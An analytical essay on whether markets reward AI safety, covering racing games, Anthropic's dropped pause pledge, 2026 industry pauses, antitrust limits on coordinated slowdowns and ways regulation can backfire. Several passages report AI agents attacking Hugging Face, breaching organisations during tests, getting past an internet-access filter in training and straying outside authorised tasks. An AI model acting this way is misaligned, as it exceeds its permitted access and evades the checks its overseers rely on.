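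In the 1980s, Pan Am ran a campaign to reassure passengers during a wave of threats against transatlantic flights. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. Glen Winn, an aviation security expert quoted by Gioino, said the industry learned from this to stop using the word "safe" in its marketing.

Gioino thinks Anthropic is making the same mistake. One of its television advertisements opened with a burning house, then showed rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether AI can be trusted. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he had thought it was satire. Gioino accepts that engineers, investors and business buyers may see Anthropic's warnings as a sign of diligence, but she expects the general public to conclude that all AI is dangerous, including Claude.

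Public warnings from Anthropic's own researchers make its safety harder to market. While the company was promoting its safeguards before the share sale, its researcher Evan Hubinger put the risk that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. He is right to say so if he believes it, but customers may avoid a product whose makers consider the technology this dangerous.

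Gioino's argument about Anthropic is sensible, but it is a guess because she has no sales figures. The comparison with airlines also leaves out why they don't need to advertise their safety. Passengers care a great deal about crashes, but regulators hold every large airline to a high standard, so most people can choose a flight by price and departure time. AI has no such standard yet, so a bank that wants a secure model has to ask each developer about security.

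### OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the closest thing to a test of whether customers punish an unsafe developer, because it was in the news for weeks.

The attack did have consequences for OpenAI. The company paused some of its training, published a technical report and cooperated with the investigation by METR and Redwood Research. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened his own investigation, Axios reported. The Federal Trade Commission has also been investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, but according to Axios that inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so it should not be counted among the consequences.

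OpenAI's customers seem to have kept paying after the attack. In mid-August, about a month after it, The Business Times reported that the company's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion. In late September, Axios put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. That figure is unconfirmed, since Axios relied on unnamed sources and OpenAI did not answer when Reuters asked about it. The two reports may also count revenue differently, so they do not show how fast the company grew between them. Still, either figure would be unlikely if OpenAI had lost a large number of customers.

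Investors do not appear to have lost confidence either. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in September that OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. The $1.4 trillion was an asking price, since OpenAI was still looking for the money.

If safety-minded customers had left OpenAI, Anthropic should have benefited most. Instead, Anthropic's growth slowed that quarter, and Mowshowitz says it struggled relative to OpenAI. But on 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Customers upset by the attack might reasonably have concluded that neither company had its agents under control.

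OpenAI also began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Some customers may have thought less of the company but still bought its new model because nothing else was as good. Others may have had contracts that ran into the following year. The revenue figures therefore show only that any business lost over the attack was small compared with the demand for a better model, not that customers ignored the attack.

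OpenAI's customers also lost no data or money in the attack, and they would probably have reacted much more strongly if they had. Zuckerberg argues that users will abandon misaligned agents. On this evidence, his argument remains plausible when the agents harm their own users, but looks weak when they harm other people.

### Would common rules bring in more customers?

A careful AI developer has trouble profiting from safety if buyers can't check how safe its products are. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 using the example of used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, the average car on offer gets worse, and buyers offer even less. A minimum standard can stop this decline by keeping the worst cars off the market.

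Aviation companies pressed for the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which gave the United States government power to license pilots and certify aircraft, because they thought flying would never reach its commercial potential unless the public believed it was safe. Passenger numbers later grew enormously, but planes also became faster, cheaper and more comfortable, so it is hard to say how much of the growth came from the rules.

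The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is a less encouraging example. One of its stated purposes was to create the trust that the digital economy needs. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's app store disappeared when the law took effect. In the following months, the number of new apps fell by half. The paper's economic model suggests that the law will reduce total app use by about a third in the long run.

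If extra trust had been worth more than the cost of compliance, app use should have risen. But the GDPR applied to every small app maker with European users, while a law like California's SB 53 spares start-ups and is unlikely to drive a third of the companies it covers out of business. It is also less likely than the GDPR to reassure anyone, since few people will read the safety plans it requires.

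It isn't clear how much distrust is limiting the use of AI. Gioino cites a Quinnipiac poll in which more than three-quarters of Americans said they trust AI only rarely or sometimes, even though a growing number use it. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, similarly found that about two-thirds used AI regularly but fewer than half were willing to trust it. It also found that 70 per cent thought AI needed regulation.

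People evidently use tools they don't trust, especially when their employer expects it or they can check the result. They may still refuse to hand over more important tasks, such as letting an agent send the emails that a chatbot already drafts for them. If developers want to sell agents that work unsupervised, distrust could lose them far more sales than we would guess from the number of current users. A rule that made agents demonstrably safer might then bring in enough sales to cover its cost. But nobody has measured this, and a survey of whether people want regulation doesn't show whether they would buy more AI if they got it.

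### The Porter hypothesis

Rules might also help companies by forcing them to innovate. Michael Porter, an economist at Harvard, proposed this for environmental regulation in 1991 and developed the idea with Claas van der Linde in 1995. They argued that pollution is often a sign of waste. A factory that pours chemicals into a river has paid for those chemicals, and a strict rule may lead its managers to find a process that uses less. Porter and van der Linde expected rules to have this effect only if they were well designed, meaning that they set a goal, let companies choose how to meet it and give them time to do so.

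Jaffe and Palmer (1997) distinguished weak and strong versions of the hypothesis. In the weak version, regulation leads companies to innovate in order to comply. In the strong version, the innovation saves or earns companies more than the rule costs them.

Economists were sceptical of the strong version from the start. Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995) asked why companies would need a regulator to show them how to make money. Defenders answer that managers are busy, habits are hard to change, and a manager who pays for a risky improvement may leave before it succeeds.

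*The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (2013), a review of two decades of research by Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, found fairly clear evidence for the weak version of the hypothesis, that stricter environmental rules lead to more innovation. The evidence on whether companies benefit overall was mixed. In one large study it discusses, by Lanoie and colleagues, which covered about 4,200 facilities in seven countries, innovation recovered only part of the cost of regulation. A later review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) reached a similar conclusion, and added that the harm to competitiveness was usually small compared with other influences on trade and investment.

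The weak version is easy to believe for AI. A duty to explain rejected loan applications, for example, would give companies a reason to fund research. The strong version holds only if AI developers are overlooking profitable safety improvements. That seems unlikely for improvements customers can see, given how quickly developers adopted RLHF.

The claim that regulation can save AI companies money is more plausible where they fail to coordinate. In Tsoy's model, each company can make the best decision available to it while the industry as a whole wastes money, so a regulator can save the industry money by setting a moderate standard for the provider. Nobody has tested this result on a real AI law.

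Porter also thought that a country can gain an advantage by regulating early, because its companies will already have suitable products when other countries adopt similar rules. The EU's AI Act could help European AI companies in this way, but only if other countries follow the EU's example. The EU itself has postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems.

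## Does competition punish a cautious company?

Competition probably hurts a developer that stops for a long time, but it seems to allow short delays. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all held back work in 2026 although no law forced them to, and there is little sign that they lost many customers as a result. That same year, Anthropic gave up its promise to stop for as long as safety required, because it expected its competitors to carry on.

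### A game with two companies

Suppose two developers are about to release their models, and each must decide whether to test thoroughly first. The numbers below are invented and stand for profit.

| | B tests | B skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 6 each | A gets 2, B gets 8 |
| A skips testing | A gets 8, B gets 2 | 4 each |

If B tests, A earns 8 by skipping and 6 by testing. If B skips, A earns 4 by skipping and 2 by testing. Skipping therefore earns A an extra 2 whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both companies skip and earn 4 each, although they would have earned 6 each if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

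Now suppose that skipping tests also has a cost, because customers leave, victims sue or a regulator imposes a fine. If that cost is more than 2, a company earns more by testing, whatever its rival does. With a cost of 3, for example, it earns 6 by testing and 5 by skipping if its rival is careful, and 2 by testing and 1 by skipping if its rival is careless.

Mark Zuckerberg and supporters of regulation could agree on the whole table and still disagree about regulation, because they disagree about how much carelessness costs a company and who imposes that cost. Zuckerberg thinks customers and courts already impose enough to deter carelessness. Supporters of regulation think the cost is still below 2, so the state has to add the rest. If customers and courts impose a cost of 1.5, the state needs to add slightly more than 0.5. But if the regulator catches only one offender in four, the fine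 has to be more than 2 to add that much on average.

The cost of skipping tests may also depend on the rival, since customers can leave a careless developer only if they can find a more careful one. Suppose skipping costs 3 when the rival tests but only 1 when the rival skips too. A then does best by testing if B tests (6 against 5) and by skipping if B skips (3 against 2). In this example, market discipline keeps both companies testing if they already do, but it can't get them to start if both are skipping. By August 2026, both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems, so customers who wanted a more careful developer had no obvious alternative.

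Companies also play this game many times. In the original table, a company that skips testing gains 2 now, but if its rival responds by skipping from then on, the first company loses 2 in every later round. Two companies that expect to compete for years, and can see what the other is doing, may both keep testing. They have much less reason to if one of them thinks its next model could win the race outright.

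### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of the race argument. In the model, several teams compete to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

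The teams also differ in how much they mind losing to each other, which the model calls enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team is just as happy if a rival builds safe AI. At an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When two teams know each other's skill, the leader's choice comes to

safety = lead / enmity

up to the maximum of 1. If the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster to 40 per cent.

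More teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger. More information about rivals' abilities can also increase it, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety it would have to give up to win.

The model has no customers or courts, and it assumes that one team wins everything. It therefore fits a race to build self-improving AI better than it fits competition to sell programming assistants.

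### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, listed levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without this commitment.

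GovAI says Anthropic's main justification was a collective action problem, like the one in the two-company game. The risk of catastrophe depends on what all frontier developers do, and Anthropic argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. One of its executives said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

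City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that Anthropic's pauses no longer apply if the company believes it isn't ahead of its competitors. This is close to how the leading team behaves in *Racing to the Precipice*, where it takes only as many safety precautions as its lead allows.

Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge is good evidence of what it expected competition to do, but not of what competition actually does. The decision didn't follow a long pause that had ruined its business. Anthropic also had other reasons, including less hope that a law would soon bind its rivals too, because it thought politicians had come to care more about competitiveness than safety. And a company that only wanted to make more money could have given the same explanation.

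The old pledge was also weaker than it sounded. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by someone who worked on it, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. Mowshowitz replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on those promises, and that breaking them makes it harder for developers to trust each other. That trust matters in the repeated game, where each of the two companies keeps testing only while it expects the other to do the same.

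### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI held back work several times in 2026, each time after something went wrong. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in August. It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra*. In September, an agent in training got past a filter that restricted its internet access. OpenAI then said it would suspend most work in which its most capable models use tools, the Press Trust of India reported. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks during internal tests.

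Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer, as it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and Meta had delayed Muse. No law required any of this. But the companies knew from the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June that the government could intervene, and they may have held back partly to avoid that.

Anthropic's next delay is more informative because it did not follow an accident. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quotes Amodei as saying the company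 wanted time to improve "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment". The weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, besides running extra tests during the delay, Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. Rojas reports that the delay does not affect the models Anthropic already sells, although some headlines said the company had paused its releases.

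### What did the delay cost?

Amodei called the delays "costly", but he seems not to have put a figure on them. The earlier example of a late launch, in which a new model raises revenue by 10 per cent, allows a rough estimate. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, about $67 billion a year at that rate. Launching such a model six weeks late would cost about $775 million, slightly more than 1 per cent of annual revenue.

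Investors did not seem to mind the delay, though the evidence for this is weak. Anthropic's shares rose 8 per cent to $99 in a single day, according to the Financial Times, as cited in HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. That added about $100 billion to the value of a company worth around $1.3 trillion, far more than the estimated loss in revenue. But the share price was volatile. The shares had been on the market for less than two weeks, and the company's value had already fallen from $2 trillion on its first day of trading.

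Anthropic may also have wanted to repair its reputation. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was facing growing criticism from the AI safety community. If its researchers and job applicants agree with the critics, racing ahead could have made it harder to keep and hire staff.

The estimate of 1 per cent of revenue would be much too low for a longer pause. Mathur reports Amodei's view that six weeks is substantial when leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from its newest models, so it could lose most of its customers if it paused for a year while its rivals carried on.

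In the two-company game, skipping precautions always raises a company's payoff by 2. In practice, the gain is small when being careful takes six weeks and very large when it takes a year. This helps to explain why Anthropic could drop its pledge in February and still voluntarily delay a model in November. The old policy could have required it to stop for as long as the safeguards took, but it chose the length of the November delay itself.

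### Amodei's plan and Sacks's answer

Amodei had already asked for a coordinated slowdown on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a swarm of badly aligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

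He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI progresses.
3. Democratic governments try to reach similar agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei thought a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers by studying them. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers use the time for alignment research.

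Sam Altman supported the plan and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed the call too, but said research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

OpenAI's quick response is a small success for what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which one company's good practice puts pressure on the others. In his November essay, he says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is his own recollection, and Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that applicants may praise a practice because they want to fit in. Still, careless companies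 can lose scarce researchers just as they can lose customers.

David Sacks thought that Anthropic and OpenAI needed no help to slow down. Constantin reports that Sacks told them they were the frontier developers, so the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He also told them to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and he rejected their demand for an approval regime.

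Sacks is right that a developer can slow down by itself, as Anthropic did in November. He also has good reason to distrust the request for an antitrust waiver. In the two-company game, both companies earn more if they agree to be careful, but companies also earn more when they agree to keep prices high. We therefore can't tell from their profits whether an agreement benefits the public.

A slowdown would also suit whoever is ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that an unrestrained race is likely to end badly, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage.

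But Sacks doesn't explain how a company could sustain a long pause while its rivals continued. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies have signed an open letter based on the same worry, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Sacks can reasonably dismiss the problem if he thinks no long pause is necessary, and he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". So he and Amodei disagree about how dangerous AI is as well as about how markets work.

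### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

Sacks told the companies to "agree" not to build superintelligence, but such an agreement could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by weighing their benefits against their harm. They treat some kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, which means they won't consider any justification.

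Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, discusses a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for coordinated pauses. If a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

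- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, even under public pressure, there is little risk, because there is no agreement.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the plan is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement to pause together, a court might treat it as an illegal limit on output without considering its effect on safety.

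An effective pause needs firm commitments, checks and penalties for cheating. Felstead points out that these same features would help a plaintiff prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement.

Safety may not be a good defence even if a court is willing to consider it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that price competition would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not their customers. But a company that lost could have to pay triple damages, so its lawyers may advise against taking the chance.

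Several other experts think existing law already allows companies to coordinate against catastrophic risks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. They note that American antitrust authorities have said companies may share information about cybersecurity. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver to discuss it.

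Lehane and Felstead are probably both right, because they are talking about different kinds of cooperation. Companies can share a way to detect deceptive models without limiting what anyone can sell, but agreeing to delay their next models does limit it. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* similarly distinguishes a promise to slow down together from a joint investment in safety research that lets each company set its own timetable. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which he needs only if those conversations are about speed.

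AI companies already face a lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow down. Subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September (ABC15, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). In November, in what appears to be the same case, a federal judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the other defendants (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 2026). Neither the lawsuit nor the ruling shows that the companies broke the law, but defending the case costs them money even if they win.

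The government seems unlikely to grant a waiver. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. The Trump administration has also called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

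Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by requiring every frontier developer by law to stop at the same danger threshold. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. A law would also be safer than a waiver, because the companies would not choose the terms.

Amodei moved in this direction in November, when he proposed a law requiring risk assessments, independent tests, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He had already called in July for a federal agency that could block the release of a model, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Sacks rejects both the waiver and the approval system. Without either, each company acts alone and can slow down only as much as competition allows.

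### Does safety research slow down only careful companies?

Some people who worry about AI take the race argument further and conclude that safety research can do harm if no regulation accompanies it. They reason as follows:

1. Developers with better models improve faster, because they attract more investment and have better AI to help with their research.
2. Careful developers improve more slowly, because safety checks take time and computing power.
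3. Careless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without regulation, careful developers adopt the safeguards that researchers recommend, and careless ones don't.

If safeguards were voluntary, each new one would slow down only the careful companies. The careless ones would take the lead and extend it. Regulation would prevent this by making every company adopt the same safeguards.

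The claim that a lead grows by itself doesn't fit recent history well. Anthropic's fast growth in early 2026 did not protect it from competition from GPT-6 Astra, and the leading American developers are still only months apart. This could change if AI takes over most of the work of building better AI, which is one of Amodei's reasons for wanting to slow down now.

Whether caution slows a company depends on the safeguard. Good safety training can leave a model almost as capable, but Anthropic's November delay lasted at least six weeks. Anthropic became one of the largest AI companies despite its caution. One of the clearest threats to punish it for that caution came from the government. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that it could lose Pentagon contracts if it didn't accept new terms for military use of its models, City AM reported.

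Careless developers are probably more dangerous than careful ones, although careful ones have accidents too. The claim that developers will adopt safeguards unevenly is less convincing, because they readily adopt safeguards that are cheap or improve the product, as they did with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The argument is more plausible for expensive safeguards such as a promise to pause. But when Anthropic decided that its rivals would not stop, it dropped its promise rather than fall behind. Careful companies weakening their safeguards to keep up may therefore be a greater danger than careless companies overtaking them.

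The argument also leaves out research that makes safety cheaper. In the two-company game, suppose a company gains 2 by skipping tests, and better tests reduce that gain to 1. A cost of 1.5 from customers and courts, which was too low before, is now enough to make both companies test. Research that reveals a new danger but no cheap remedy has the opposite effect, because it gives a careful company more to do. That strengthens the case for a rule that applies to everyone, and legislators need such research to write a sensible one.

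## Can regulation make AI less safe?

A rule that binds every developer could stop careless companies from undercutting careful ones, but only if it requires something useful. A bad rule can make AI more dangerous than having no rule, for example by keeping safety researchers busy with the wrong problem. This is the best reason for someone who fears AI to oppose regulation, because it has nothing to do with profit. It justifies opposing some rules but is a much weaker argument against all regulation.

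### Tabarrok's argument against governments

In *AI Regulation Is Unsafe* (2024), Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technology, argues that people who worry about AI are too quick to ask for government control. He says that even if AI companies put the world at risk, governments wouldn't necessarily do better.

Tabarrok expects AI rules to obstruct useful products and do little about the worst dangers. Politicians want to win the next election, so they have little reason to prevent harm that would come much later or fall mostly on foreigners. Governments also compete militarily, which gives them a reason to speed up some of the most dangerous uses of AI. Well-organised groups lobby for rules that protect their incomes at everyone else's expense, which economists call rent-seeking.

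*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* gives environmental review as an example of well-intentioned regulation that backfired. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, American federal agencies must study the environmental effects of a major project before they approve it, and opponents can sue if they think the study missed something. As a result, a wind farm or power line that would reduce pollution can spend years in review. The same piece adds that the law as enforced has exemptions that speed up oil and gas projects, but none for many similar renewable ones.

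But Congress also passed the Clean Air Act in 1970, which directly limits pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency estimates that its 1990 amendments prevented about 230,000 early deaths in 2020. The agency was assessing its own work, but the benefit would be large even if the true figure were a tenth of that. An AI law that required a long study before every release would resemble the first of these laws. A law that banned the release of models that can help a novice build a biological weapon would be more like the Clean Air Act.

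The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic's contracts is consistent with Tabarrok's military argument. But a government can build military AI whether or not it regulates companies, so repealing California's reporting requirements wouldn't make the Pentagon more cautious. The argument is mainly an objection to laws that let officials decide which models companies may release, because an administration could use that power to punish a company that refused to work with its army.

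### Should governments wait for the harm?

The economist John Cochrane objects to regulating a technology before anyone knows what it will do. In *AI, Society, and Democracy* (2024), he argues that regulators failed to foresee the effects of major inventions from the printing press to the internet. He thinks AI regulators would lack the necessary information too, and that industry would capture them. He also fears that rules about what AI may tell people would become censorship. He would rely on competition and the rule of law instead, and deal with problems as they arise.

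This argument is convincing for effects that depend on how millions of people choose to use AI, such as changes in employment or political opinion. A regulator who tried to plan for them in 2024 would probably have guessed wrong. Waiting also does little harm when the first accidents are small and people can repair the damage.

Cochrane's argument is less convincing when a developer can test for a danger and nobody can undo the harm. For example, an evaluator may be able to discover before release that a model can guide someone through making a virus, and learning this from an outbreak would be far worse. Cochrane says little about such cases because he was mainly answering fears about democracy and jobs.

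Dario Amodei used to agree with part of Cochrane's argument. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he says that in 2023 and 2024 a detailed law would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the most important risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report incidents, so that legislators could learn what to regulate. He now considers the risks clear enough for binding rules, mainly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed how dangerous frontier models could be for cybersecurity.

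Amodei also mentions the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often can't predict a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Cochrane emphasises the difficulty of predicting the effects early, while advocates of early regulation emphasise the difficulty of managing them later.

### Safety staff working on the wrong problem

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* includes a story about a safety researcher whose company needs official approval for a new model. The model has become slightly worse at recognising people with facial tattoos or partly shaved heads, and the regulator won't approve it until she fixes this. She is much more worried about abilities that nobody has explored properly, but her manager orders her to work only on the approval.

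The best evidence for this mechanism comes from Amodei, who supports regulation. He says in a footnote that Anthropic has seen it several times under its own voluntary safety policy. When the company gives itself a fixed list of requirements, he says, the ones that matter very little can easily take up 95 per cent of its compliance work, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. The 95 per cent figure is illustrative. Anthropic had this problem even though it wrote the policy itself, knew its own models and could change the rules whenever it liked, and a legislature has none of these advantages.

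Amodei had the same worry about SB 1047, the bill that SB 53 replaced. He told KQED that the bill's precise tests would have been too rigid and quickly out of date (*SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*).

SB 53 avoids a fixed list by letting each developer write its own safety plan. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, whose author wants a ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe, warns that a duty to publish and follow such a plan may lead companies to promise very little. A legislature therefore must choose between detailed rules that may become outdated and flexible ones that may require almost nothing. An agency that can update its tests every few months could be a compromise, but it would have more power for companies to capture.

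### Other ways a rule could backfire

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* describes three more ways for a rule to do harm:

- An agency that rations computing power turns down a harmless experiment on how models work, but approves huge training runs by defence contractors and leading developers, who know how to fill in the forms.
- The United States shuts down its AI companies in a panic. Researchers move abroad, and within one to four years AI is as advanced as before, but in countries that care less about safety.
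- A licence requirement for large models makes it illegal to give powerful models away. Everyone has to buy from a few licensed companies, whose profits double and pay for even faster development.

These three stories concern rationing, bans and licences. SB 53 contains none of those measures, so a legislator could take the stories seriously and still vote for it. The stories are much more relevant to the stronger rules that many safety campaigners want.

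Companies may also disguise new models as old ones. *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* predicts that developers will present a more dangerous model as a slight improvement on the previous one to avoid costly recertification, and gives Boeing's 737 MAX as an example. Boeing had the plane certified as a version of the existing 737, which spared airlines much of the cost of retraining their pilots. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software that most pilots had never heard of pushed the planes' noses down. AI developers could disguise a new product more easily than Boeing, since they choose their models' names and version numbers. Regulators could prevent this by requiring new tests whenever a model's abilities improve by a certain amount, whatever the company calls the model.

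A weak law may also give politicians an excuse to stop regulating. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* calls this regulation fatigue, but it also considers the opposite possibility, that a small law makes a bigger one easier to pass. It finds the research on this question inconclusive. A 1983 review also found mixed results in experiments on whether people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one. The paper still concludes that weak rules do some good, partly because published tests and whistleblower protections make the public more likely to hear about alarming behaviour.

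One reply to these arguments in online debates was that even flawed regulation is a better starting point than none, provided that AI improves gradually and causes some smaller accidents first, because legislators can then correct the rules. Another was that officials are indeed bad at technical detail, so governments should agree to pause AI development, which requires less expertise than writing detailed rules. A pause would address the worry about incompetence, but it would make research abroad a bigger problem unless nearly every important country joined.

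Some critics of regulation said that rent-seeking is certain while an AI catastrophe is speculative. A supporter answered in 2023 that dangerous AI might be about four years away. People who expect it that soon can tolerate a lot of rent-seeking, which means that much of this disagreement is about AI rather than government.

### How a weak minimum can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show mathematically how a minimum safety standard can make a product less safe. In their model, a generalist builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Events happen in this order:

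1. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the generalist's model, the specialist's finished product, or both.
2. The two companies agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The generalist decides how safe to make its model.
4. The specialist decides how much safety to add.
5. The companies sell the product and divide the revenue as agreed.

In the simplest version, customers pay for safety, so the revenue equals the safety of the finished product, s. If g is the safety of the generalist's model and d is the generalist's share of the revenue, the profits are:

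generalist: d · s − g²

specialist: (1 − d) · s − (s − g)²

The squares mean that each additional unit of safety costs more than the last. Without regulation, the companies in the example divide the revenue equally. The generalist stops investing at 0.25, because going further would cost more than its half of the extra revenue. The specialist adds another 0.25 and stops for the same reason. The product's safety level is then 0.50, and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

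Now suppose the law requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, which it already exceeds, but requires nothing of the generalist. The generalist knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 however little the generalist invests. If they still divide the revenue equally, the generalist can invest nothing and earn 0.245. Safety then falls to 0.49, and the specialist, who has to do all the work, earns only 0.005.

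The companies can foresee this when they negotiate. Laufer and colleagues assume that the companies choose the revenue split that maximises their combined profit, which gives the generalist about 88 per cent. With so small a share, the specialist would abandon the product unless the generalist did half the safety work, so each contributes 0.245. Safety still falls to 0.49, and the specialist makes no profit.

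| Minimum required by law | Generalist's safety work | Specialist's safety work | Final safety | Profit of each company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 each |
| 0.49 for the finished product only | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.49 | Generalist 0.37, specialist 0 |
| 0.5 for the general model and 1 for the finished product | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 each |

The same formulas can produce a larger drop than the one from 0.50 to 0.49. If the companies always divide the revenue equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes it profitable for the generalist to stop investing. A minimum of 0.38 would then reduce safety by about a quarter, from 0.50 to 0.38. A minimum below 0.375 would change nothing. A minimum of 0.5 or more can't make the product less safe, although one that is far too high would make the companies give it up.

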